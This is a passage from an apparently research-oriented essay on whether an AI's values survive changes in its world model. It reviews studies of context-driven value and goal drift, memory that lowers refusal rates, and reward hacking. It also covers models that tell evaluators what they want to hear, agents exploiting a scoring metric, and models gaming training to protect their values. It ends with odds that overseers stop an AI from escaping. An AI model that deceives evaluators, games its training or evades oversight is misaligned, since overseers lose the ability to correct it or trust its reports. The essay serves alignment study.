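The corridor agent recovered by computation alone because its reward model was right. If the reward model had still predicted 4 for the left exit, more sweeps would only have reinforced the wrong choice. The agent would have needed new experience of the exit, just as an outdated reward model needs new ratings.

MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, uses extra computation to update its value estimates from old experience. It returns to stored games and runs its search again with the latest network, which gives it fresh targets for its values and choices. But the rewards recorded in those games stay the same, so the new targets can't reflect a change in how much something is worth having.

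In each of these cases, the agent still has a fact about reward to learn. The left exit gives a reward of 1, and the raters prefer 200 words. The mouse that has had its fill of chocolate is different because what it wants has changed, and it couldn't learn this from a better estimate of how many drinks the lever produces. The agent in Armstrong's example, which wanted to maximize happiness over time and then learned relativity, is in a worse position. It can plan perfectly with either clock, but it can't work out by planning which clock its goal refers to.

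This limits how far evidence about value functions can support either side. Agents that recover from a lag show that reward estimates can catch up with a new world model, as gradualists need, but not that the reward still represents what its designers wanted. Byrnes's objection concerns a mismatch between the reward and those wishes, which a shorter lag would only make worse.

A designer might protect the standard of evaluation instead of updating it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an agent that uses a frozen evaluator to compare two candidate policies. In a small box-moving game, this kept the agent from exploiting a flaw in its reward, even when it predicted the results with a rough learned model. The method works only while the evaluator still ranks cheating below honest play. The evaluator could still process the agent's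 observations in that game because their form stayed the same. Nijjer's frozen actor, by contrast, stopped working when the representations it took as input changed.

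## New understanding gained while the weights stay fixed

Nijjer's frozen actor failed because the world model it relied on was still training. A deployed language model can change its understanding of the world with all its weights frozen, by reasoning to a new conclusion, reading a long report, or consulting notes it stored in an earlier session. No gradient update follows, so nothing adjusts its values to fit what it has learned. This problem already applies to agents in use today, whereas Byrnes's argument about autonomous learning concerns future AIs that rewrite their own weights.

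### How fixed weights can produce changing values

New context can change a language model's beliefs, its preferences or both while its weights stay fixed, because the weights work like a formula and the context is one of the inputs. As the model processes each token, it uses information from earlier tokens, so the same word or proposed action produces different activations after different text. Later layers use these activations to compute both what the model predicts and how strongly it favors an action.

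In the two-unit network, a long conversation that turned the pattern for honesty by 60° would cut honesty's value from 1 to 0.5. After deployment, no weight update would correct this, so the value would stay wrong for as long as the conversation remained in context. Critics can therefore object that the gradualist argument relies on a correction step that is missing when the weights are fixed.

Gradualists can reply that training has already taught the model a rule for applying its values to whatever the context contains. If a model that learned to protect patients reads that a new drug is dangerous, its advice should change at once, without a weight update.

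The two-unit network can follow such a rule if we add a unit c, which is 0 when the context uses the old pattern for honesty and 1 when it uses the new pattern, (0, 1). The network then computes

value = (1 − c)·h₁ + c·h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the activities of the original two units. Honesty gets a value of 1 either way. But the network will learn the second term only if its training included contexts with c = 1, or changes similar enough to teach the same lesson. Without that term, honesty's value in the new context is 0. The reply thus replaces correction with generalization, and an ontological crisis may be unlike anything in the training data.

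If the objection is right, a model's behavior should get worse as its context departs further from its training, and it shouldn't recover without help. If the reply is right, a model should act well on new facts immediately, and training on more varied contexts should make it more reliable. On either view, clearing the context should restore the original behavior, because the weights haven't changed.

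Bad behavior after a change of context can have two causes. Suppose a medical assistant has learned to put patients' safety first. During a long task, it reads that drug A, which it used to recommend, harms people with kidney disease.

| Outcome | What the assistant does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It applies its values sensibly to the new fact | It stops recommending drug A to these patients | Nothing needs fixing |
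| The context displaces its values | After hundreds of messages about sales targets, it recommends drug A despite knowing the danger | Removing the pressure or strengthening the value |
| Its values are unchanged but it misapplies them | It still puts safety first, but follows an old note that calls drug A the safest choice | Correcting the note or making the model use the new fact |

### Rearranging familiar words

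Context can change a model's representations a great deal. In *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed everyday words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then took a random walk around the grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words they landed on, without mentioning the grid. To predict the next word, the model had to infer which words were neighbors.

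With enough text, the model's representations of the words formed a grid too. The researchers measured this with

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average representation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. E falls as neighbors' representations move closer together. It reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but nearly opposite each other in a deep one, as the ring required.

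The representations reorganized suddenly within a single context, which is a problem for any argument that relies on small steps. But the old concepts sometimes survived. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle still dominated the model's representations. The model also learned to follow the new order, which appeared in less prominent dimensions. A value that depended on the usual cycle could therefore have kept working.

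A new representation may also fail to affect what the model does. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). The models usually chose a valid next word when the walk appeared in their own reply. They struggled when it appeared in the user's message and they had to answer afterward, although their representations of the grid were about equally good in both cases.

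Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to another word. On a four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40 percent of the time. Some models exceeded 75 percent when given every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but had trouble using the grid they had inferred. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, did better when the words lay along a line but also failed on grids.

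This counts against the idea that new understanding automatically affects everything a model does. A new representation that the model doesn't use is unlikely to displace a value, but the model can then keep acting on its old understanding. These were artificial word puzzles, though, and a plainly worded warning about a drug should be much easier to use than a grid that nobody has described.

### When a conversation changes what counts as true

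In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more natural contexts. They found a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones along this direction. A similar direction for ethics also reversed.

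These directions might only have tracked which answer the model expected to give. So the researchers found a new factuality direction that also worked on opposite day, and tested it in two longer conversations, one where an AI discusses its own consciousness and another where it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The direction still reversed for questions about the topic of each conversation, but mostly did not for general science questions. The model's accuracy changed in a similar way.

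| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

When the model read a debate in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, its representations switched back and forth with each speaker, so it probably hadn't come to a new view of the world. A science fiction story had little effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role the conversation gives it. The shifts in its representations were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so greater capability may make them larger.

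A model's values can be displaced when it changes roles. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations that gradually moved models away from their usual Assistant character. Some users had pushed for this, but in other cases the subject matter was enough. The models then reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts. Harmful behavior decreased when the researchers limited how far the models' activity could move along the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This correction works without changing the weights, but it restores a character that training had already produced. It doesn't show how that character should apply its values to a new discovery.

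### Opinions that shift as text accumulates

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In one task, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. The researchers also gave the models practical choices that implied an opinion, such as which tool to use. The table shows how often the models changed their answers or choices.

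| Model | Answers after debate | Choices after debate | Answers after reading | Choices after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

GPT-5's answers changed early in a conversation, while its choices kept shifting further as the conversation went on. Someone who only asked the model for its opinions would have missed part of the change.

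Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the debates used questions on which models tend to disagree, and a good argument should sometimes change an agent's mind. But Geng and colleagues found signs that arguments weren't the main cause. In a smaller test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading conservative books, and the rate was the same when the researchers hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each survey topic. The model seems to have picked up the books' general slant, which looks more like displacement than learning from evidence.

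Other measurements suggest much more stability. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studied repeated conversations between simulated people, each assigned a value profile from the World Values Survey. By a strict measure, only 1.9 percent drifted when GPT-4o simulated them, and 6.4 percent when Gemma-4-E4B did. But the population as a whole had shifted from its assigned profiles toward an emphasis on survival and security. The drift measure used each person's first two conversations as its baseline, so it couldn't detect a change that had occurred by then.

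### Goals in a simulated investment fund

Long-running agents also have to stick to a goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails that pressured them to pursue the other goal. The drift score was the share of the budget an agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share with it. A fall from 80 to 60 percent, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

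When the goal was stated simply, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. More forceful instructions greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Drift never led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to buy the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had more than 90,000 tokens of earlier text.

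To find out why agents drifted, the researchers replaced the earlier rounds with one token repeated many times. This caused little drift, so context length alone wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of examples. The agents appeared to be copying patterns in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

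The experiment set these goals in a prompt, so it didn't directly test values learned in training. Those values may have caused some of the drift, since the most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, when an agent told to ignore emissions starts to consider them, its trained values may be overriding the prompt.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when the researchers asked the models to take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

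Some agents had the right goal but applied it badly. After a long period of investing for low emissions, they put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but failed to sell their old holdings. In another test, the researchers edited the system prompt halfway through to reverse the goal. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version that reasoned before acting usually succeeded.

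The improvement since GPT-4o mini supports the gradualist reply, because it suggests that training can teach a model to keep a goal in contexts it has never seen. The inherited drift favors the objection, since a model that seemed reliable when continuing its own history drifted when continuing another agent's. A general ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the difference well. Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt better than most models when a user contradicted it, but it readily continued another agent's drift.

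### What agents carry over in memory

Many agents also store notes and retrieve them in later sessions, so starting a new conversation doesn't necessarily remove a harmful influence. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a concern about costs. The models had to choose settings for software tools in 105 situations where those traits were irrelevant. For instance, an agent that remembers a user likes cheap flights might choose a cheap but inadequate backup for medical records. The settings got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Warnings in the prompt and filters for irrelevant memories only partly solved the problem.

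In these cases, the agent applies a real preference in the wrong place, though it may still be trying to serve its user. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) identifies a related failure, in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the updated one is already in its context, so better retrieval can't fix the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that reuse a stored procedure after the goal or environment has changed. It also cites a test in which agents, on average, kept their memory in line with a changing world well under 40 percent of the time.

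Summarizing old notes can distort them further. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summaries can gradually change the recorded strength of a user's preference. Suppose each summary has a 95 percent chance of preserving the word "usually" in "usually prefers the cheapest option", and later summaries never restore the word once it is lost. After 20 summaries, the chance that it is still there is about 36 percent.

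Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated strategies from its earlier coding work. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percent and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, although its weights had not changed. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents with contaminated memories, attacks succeeded much less often once the researchers removed the memory. This supports the expectation that frozen weights preserve the original behavior, at least where memory caused the change.

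Undoing only part of the context may not reverse its effects. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed two sentences of an agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The restoration closed only about 2 percent of the gap between GPT-4o mini's answers and its original ones. The memories may have preserved the edit's effect, but the researchers measured differences in wording, and any 50 memories might have changed the wording that much.

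Designers can add a correction step outside the weights. The method in *GLOVE* (2026) checks an agent's memories against its current environment. After researchers changed the meaning of terms in a simulated online shop, agents with this check recovered to a success rate of about 90 percent, while agents with a system that let old memories fade reached 20 percent. This is good evidence that an agent can repair outdated beliefs without a gradient update, but an agent can't learn from a failed purchase that it has come to want the wrong things.

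### One model as a chatbot and as an agent

If values depend on context, the same model might show different values when answering questions than when carrying out tasks. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task sets two values against each other without naming them, and another model scores the agent's actions for signs of both. The tasks cover 332 values from 28 psychological frameworks.

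Four models received the same dilemmas in two forms, as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. Their priorities differed sharply between the two. Some of the gap may come from the measurement, since one test records a chosen answer and the other relies on a judge to score a long series of actions.

Another comparison avoids this problem by using the same tasks and scoring throughout. Dong and colleagues ran three of their 14 models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and passes its actions to the environment. They scored each value from 0 to 10 and calculated the range of each model's scores for that value across harnesses. Of the 93 ranges, 74 percent exceeded 1 point and 26 percent exceeded 2. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in a basic harness to 8.48 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

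For comparison, the 14 models' average scores on a set of moral values ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27 in the basic harness, though averages hide some variation. Each value appears in only about 26 tasks on average, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences between harnesses. But the larger differences occurred with identical weights, which is good evidence that training alone doesn't determine which values an agent acts on.

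The effects also varied by model. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. A developer therefore couldn't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's score. These shifts are a problem for the claim that training teaches one rule that works in any context, although some could be sensible responses to different instructions.

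Operators can also change an agent's priorities deliberately. Dong and colleagues told the three models to rank five moral values in an unfamiliar order. When the order was in an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the intended place. When it was in a *skill*, a set of instructions built into the harness, the average was 3.7 in each model's best harness. The agents may simply have been following instructions, as developers train them to do.

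*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, the values endorsed on a questionnaire only weakly matched those expressed in specific decisions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) shows how this gap between words and actions can arise in an agent that uses websites. Some agents mentioned sustainability in their reasoning and looked for suitable products, but then chose whatever was on display or had a discount badge. Such a choice could be displacement or misapplication, and the final action alone doesn't show which.

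### Writing lessons back into the weights

Some systems don't leave the weights frozen for long. OpenClaw-RL, which Dong and colleagues cite, updates them by training agents through conversation. But a gradient update corrects a drifted value only if its training target comes from something other than the drifted behavior.

Suppose a long conversation has turned the pattern for honesty to (0.3, 0.95), so its value there is 0.3, while in a fresh conversation it is still 1. A system might save what the model has learned by training it to act without the conversation as it acted during it. The target for the original pattern, (1, 0), is then 0.3:

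w ← (1, 0) + (0.3 − 1)·(1, 0) = (0.3, 0)

Honesty now has a value of 0.3 in every fresh conversation, and clearing the context no longer helps. If outside feedback rewarded honesty in both settings, training could instead settle on w = (1, 0.73), which gives honesty a value of about 1 in both.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* draws a similar contrast. When agents retrain their own models, safety declines cumulatively, whereas a specific incident in an agent's memory can be enough to change its behavior. Developers can delete a bad memory, but a bad weight update is harder to isolate. Its effects may spread well beyond the original lesson, as they did when GPT-4o learned to write insecure code. Developers can restore earlier weights, but they then lose the useful lessons too.

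Feedback from outside the agent won't necessarily help either. The coding agent that refused fewer harmful requests had been using strategies from its own past work. If its developers had rewarded it only for completing coding tasks, the updates would have strengthened the strategies that worked, regardless of how those strategies affected its refusals.

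## Whether feedback can still judge behavior after the concepts change

Co-adaptation needs feedback that distinguishes good behavior from bad in terms of the new ontology. The two-unit example assumed such feedback, but it may be missing when an AI learns distinctions that the people or systems scoring it can't make.

### When two values earn the same reward

Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", that developers have far more control over an AI's training than anyone has over a person's upbringing. Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, raised a problem for this view in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Suppose a model has learned from its pretraining text that overseers press a thumbs-up button when they like an answer, and in all of its training so far, the button has been pressed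 exactly when the human was happy. Marks asked whether the model would come to value the human's happiness or the button press. He thought the answer wasn't obvious, because both are simple ideas to a model that knows a lot about the world.

The two-unit network shows why reward can't settle the question. Let the first unit be active when the person is happy, and the second when someone presses the button. A good answer always produces the pattern (1, 1), so the network values it at w₁ + w₂. If the correct value is 1, each gradient update changes both weights equally:

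change in w₁ = change in w₂ = η(1 − w₁ − w₂)

Here η is the step size. The updates never change the difference between the weights, and they stop when the weights add up to 1. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit the training data perfectly. They give different results only if someone presses the button while the person is unhappy, which produces the pattern (0, 1).

If such cases come up in training, the result depends on how the overseer scores them. In the table, both weights start at 0.

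| Training cases | Overseer's score when the button is pressed but the person is unhappy | Final weights | Network's value for such a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and the button always go together | No such cases | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| They sometimes separate, and the overseer notices | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| They sometimes separate, and the overseer is fooled | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

A network's natural bias toward humanlike concepts might break the tie in the first row in favor of happiness. That bias doesn't help in the third row, where the wrong value gets more reward. Marks made a similar point about the difference between looking good to evaluators and being good. If looking good consistently gets more reward, the network's initial bias will protect it only if training stops early, and the developers would then need some reason to think its values were already robust.

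When a model's ontology changes, feedback that fit one concept can fit two new ones equally well. For example, a model might start with a single concept of approval and later distinguish the person's feelings from the press of a button. All the earlier feedback fits both new concepts, just as every ordinary happy life fits both of Armstrong's clocks.

In the same discussion, Belrose pointed out to Byrnes that developers can interrupt an AI's reasoning, make it explain itself, return it to an earlier state and run controlled experiments. This should help them find cases where two candidate values would lead to different behavior, though someone still has to recognize which behavior is good.

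### Asking an AI what it knows

An overseer who can't observe something might ask the AI about it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the difficulty of getting an honest reply the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. A network may learn to report what it knows, or what a person would believe from the evidence they can see. Both kinds of report fit the training data wherever the person is right.

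Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that its evaluator would consider most probable. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct.

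Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 simple programs correctly. An honest network and an evaluation simulator both get a perfect score. The next 100 programs are harder, and 30 of them contain bugs that the engineer would miss. The honest network reports these bugs and the simulator doesn't. If the developers never train on the harder programs, their feedback doesn't favor either network. If they train on them using the engineer's labels, the honest network scores 70 and the simulator scores 100, so training penalizes honesty.

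Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible on the training objective is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of the best-performing AIs over the others may still produce an evaluation simulator.

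Gradualists can answer the second result by pointing out that real training favors some solutions over others. It starts from pretrained representations and tends to find simple solutions first, and either of these might make honesty more likely. The theorem shows that feedback on behavior can't guarantee an honest AI, but it doesn't show that a dishonest one is likely. The first result is harder to answer, because training that fully maximized a mistaken reward would remove any leaning toward honesty.

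The proofs assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues point out that the world model of an AI with very different concepts might contain nothing that matches the question, and ask what an honest answer would then be. An ontological crisis adds this difficulty to the ones in the theorems.

### Human approval and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report what seems to be a case of training that rewards what looks right. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, with rewards meant to imitate human approval. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The training barely improved accuracy, but it made the wrong outputs more convincing. In one version of the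 story task, people accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65.1 percent after it. For programs, the share of wrong outputs accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious flaws in the experiment. The reward model had scored answers about a story without access to the story, so it had little basis for judging whether they were correct. The language model could hardly learn to answer correctly either, because it was given only a short extract, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

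When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They found no sign that the model was exploiting its reward. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the original setups and didn't redo the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that commercial systems trained on user feedback have already shown this effect.

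The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The correction is more informative because it shows that the same kind of reward taught accuracy only when the reward model had the relevant information. An overseer who lacks an AI's new concepts may be in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story.

### What a weak teacher can pass on

Researchers can study this problem with *weak-to-strong* experiments, in which a weak model plays the part of the human overseer and labels the training data for a stronger one. The researchers know the true answers, so they can calculate how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieves:

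performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on true answers − teacher)

Suppose a teacher model scores 60 percent and a student model trained on its answers scores 70. If the same student would score 80 after training on true answers, it has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 80. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level model could recover a substantial part of such a gap with only a GPT-2-level teacher, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts.

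This helps the gradualist argument, because the student didn't just copy its teacher's errors. But the kind of error matters. If a teacher mislabels 20 percent of cases at random, its labels are still right 80 percent of the time for every kind of case, so the simplest rule that fits them well is the correct one. If the teacher instead mislabels one particular kind of case every time, a simple rule can fit the mistakes too, and more labels from that teacher won't correct them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for a simplified network. Pretraining lets the student overtake its teacher at first, but the improvement then stops at a level set by the teacher's bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

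An overseer who lacks the concept needed to tell two things apart will miss the difference every time, so the student has no correct labels from which to learn it.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to deal with systematic errors by telling the model about them. They asked a 7-billion-parameter language model whether a user had solved a simple addition problem correctly. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If s is spread evenly over that range, it averages 1, so always agreeing earns as much on average as telling the truth. As this tie would suggest, ordinary training left the model's rate of wrongly agreeing at 47.9 percent, almost exactly where it started.

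Harris and colleagues then added a label to each prompt describing how easily the evaluator was swayed. After this training, they told the model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, which it had never been told in training. The rate at which it wrongly agreed fell to an average of 21.6 percent, although three of the nine training runs showed little benefit. Feedback that is wrong in a known way can thus still be used to train the right behavior. But the developers have to know what the flaw is and how strong it is in each case, and they won't know this if the flaw involves a concept they don't have.

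*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared human researchers with Claude agents on a weak-to-strong problem in which a model had to pick the better of two chat replies. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

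The agents never saw the true answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered, so the true answers still influenced which methods they chose. People overseeing an AI that understands more than they do would have no such score. The agents also exploited the scoring. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them do well without using the weak teacher. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

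### Giving the judge a critic

Developers can supplement a weak judge with a second strong model that criticizes the first one's answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed and defended a solution, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and the last column of the table shows how much the critic raised it.

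| Debater | Problems it solves alone | Judge | Problems it solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

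In the three pairs that benefited, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. That error matters most in training because it rewards bad reasoning. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just noting that the debaters disagreed. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, but it suggests where debate would work poorly after a change of ontology. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on a particular input, but if the critic's claim depends on a concept the judge doesn't have, the judge can only decide whom to believe.

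Methods like this one are forms of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Getting the reward right while values form

Turner doubted that reward has to be so reliable. In a discussion of the diamond robot, a reader wanted the reward to stay accurate even if, say, the AI hid a diamond from the system that checks for one. Turner replied that only the rewards an AI actually receives can shape it, so trainers need to be careful about the situations it meets until it is intelligent enough to steer its own training. That is a much smaller task than designing a reward that is right in every possible situation.

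The example of the thumbs-up button supports Turner up to a point. A case that never occurs in training produces no gradient update, whatever score the overseer would have given it. Occasional mistakes by the overseer are also tolerable. If the overseer is fooled in a tenth of the cases where happiness and the button diverge, the weights settle at about 0.9 on happiness and 0.1 on the button, which is mostly right.

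Early learning can help too, as it did for the diamond concept. A network that valued happiness before it had any concept of the button keeps valuing happiness for as long as happiness and the button go together. Marks noted that a model can't value the button until it knows about it, and that training can't favor tricking the overseer until the model can do it well. But a language model may know about both the button and tricking the overseer from pretraining, before it receives any reward.

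Mistakes do more damage when they all push the weights in the same direction. Suppose a network starts with the right weights, (1, 0), and the overseer is fooled every time the button and happiness differ. With a step size of 0.1, and enough ordinary cases in between to keep the sum of the weights at 1, each mistake moves 5 percent of happiness's remaining weight to the button. After 14 mistakes, happiness has lost just over half its weight.

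The reader who disagreed with Turner listed ways this could happen by accident, such as software freezing for a few minutes or someone mistaking a cubic zirconia for a diamond. The reader also thought that if an AI has many similar concepts, its values could slide from one to the next without inner conflict, much as people's political views shift with the culture around them.

Turner's condition is easier to meet for diamonds than for human values, because a trainer can check that there is a diamond at the end of a maze no matter how intelligent the robot has become. It is also unclear when values finish forming. If they adjust for as long as the world model changes, as gradualists believe, then the reward has to stay correct for that whole time, even after the AI understands more than its overseer.

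Turner expects the robot to take over by then and protect its own values. But a model that understands its training may behave well to keep training from changing its values, good or bad. Feedback on its behavior then wouldn't correct the bad ones.

### Passing alignment from model to model

Even if people can't judge a very capable AI, a slightly less capable AI might be able to. Pope and Belrose argued that each generation of controllable AIs can help to control the next, with no obvious end to the process. In late 2025, a reader made a fuller version of the argument in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger argues there that overseeing a smarter system is hard because the overseer can't reliably find out what the system is doing.

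The comment compares the process to a proof by induction that starts with Claude 3 Opus, which the commenter considers aligned. Claude 3 Opus helps align a successor that is only slightly more capable, which helps align the next model, and so on. The successor is less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so the overseer can instill good values early, and later training only has to keep them.

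Small steps like these should keep the overseer's concepts close to those of the model it judges. However, the evidence that early values last is mixed. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits was hard to undo, but its midtraining documents had little effect on realistic tasks. The successor also overtakes its overseer at the end of training, when the overseer is least able to notice that an early value now means something different.

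The commenter argued that a weaker overseer can still supervise, citing an experiment in which people with an AI assistant supervised better than people alone. Other readers replied that people and AIs had complementary skills at the time. In one task, the people had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the AI could read all of it. We can't infer from this result what happens when the overseer is worse at everything.

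Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to calculate how a chain of overseers would fare. They use Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer's rating at a task is G and the rating of the model trying to evade it is H, the overseer succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. If the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and skill at both overseeing and evading rises point for point with general ability, that chance depends mainly on how much easier overseeing is than evading when both sides are equally capable.

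| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps help only if the overseer starts with an advantage. Even then, too many steps slightly lower the chance of success, because each one is another chance to fail. If each 400-point advance has a 94 percent chance of success, ten in a row have about a 54 percent chance of all succeeding.

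Engels and colleagues estimated the real ratings by having language models play four games. At a gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, they predict success rates of 9.4 percent for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company, 10.0 percent for finding hidden flaws in code, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia and 51.7 percent for judging a debate. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate figure is hardly better than chance.

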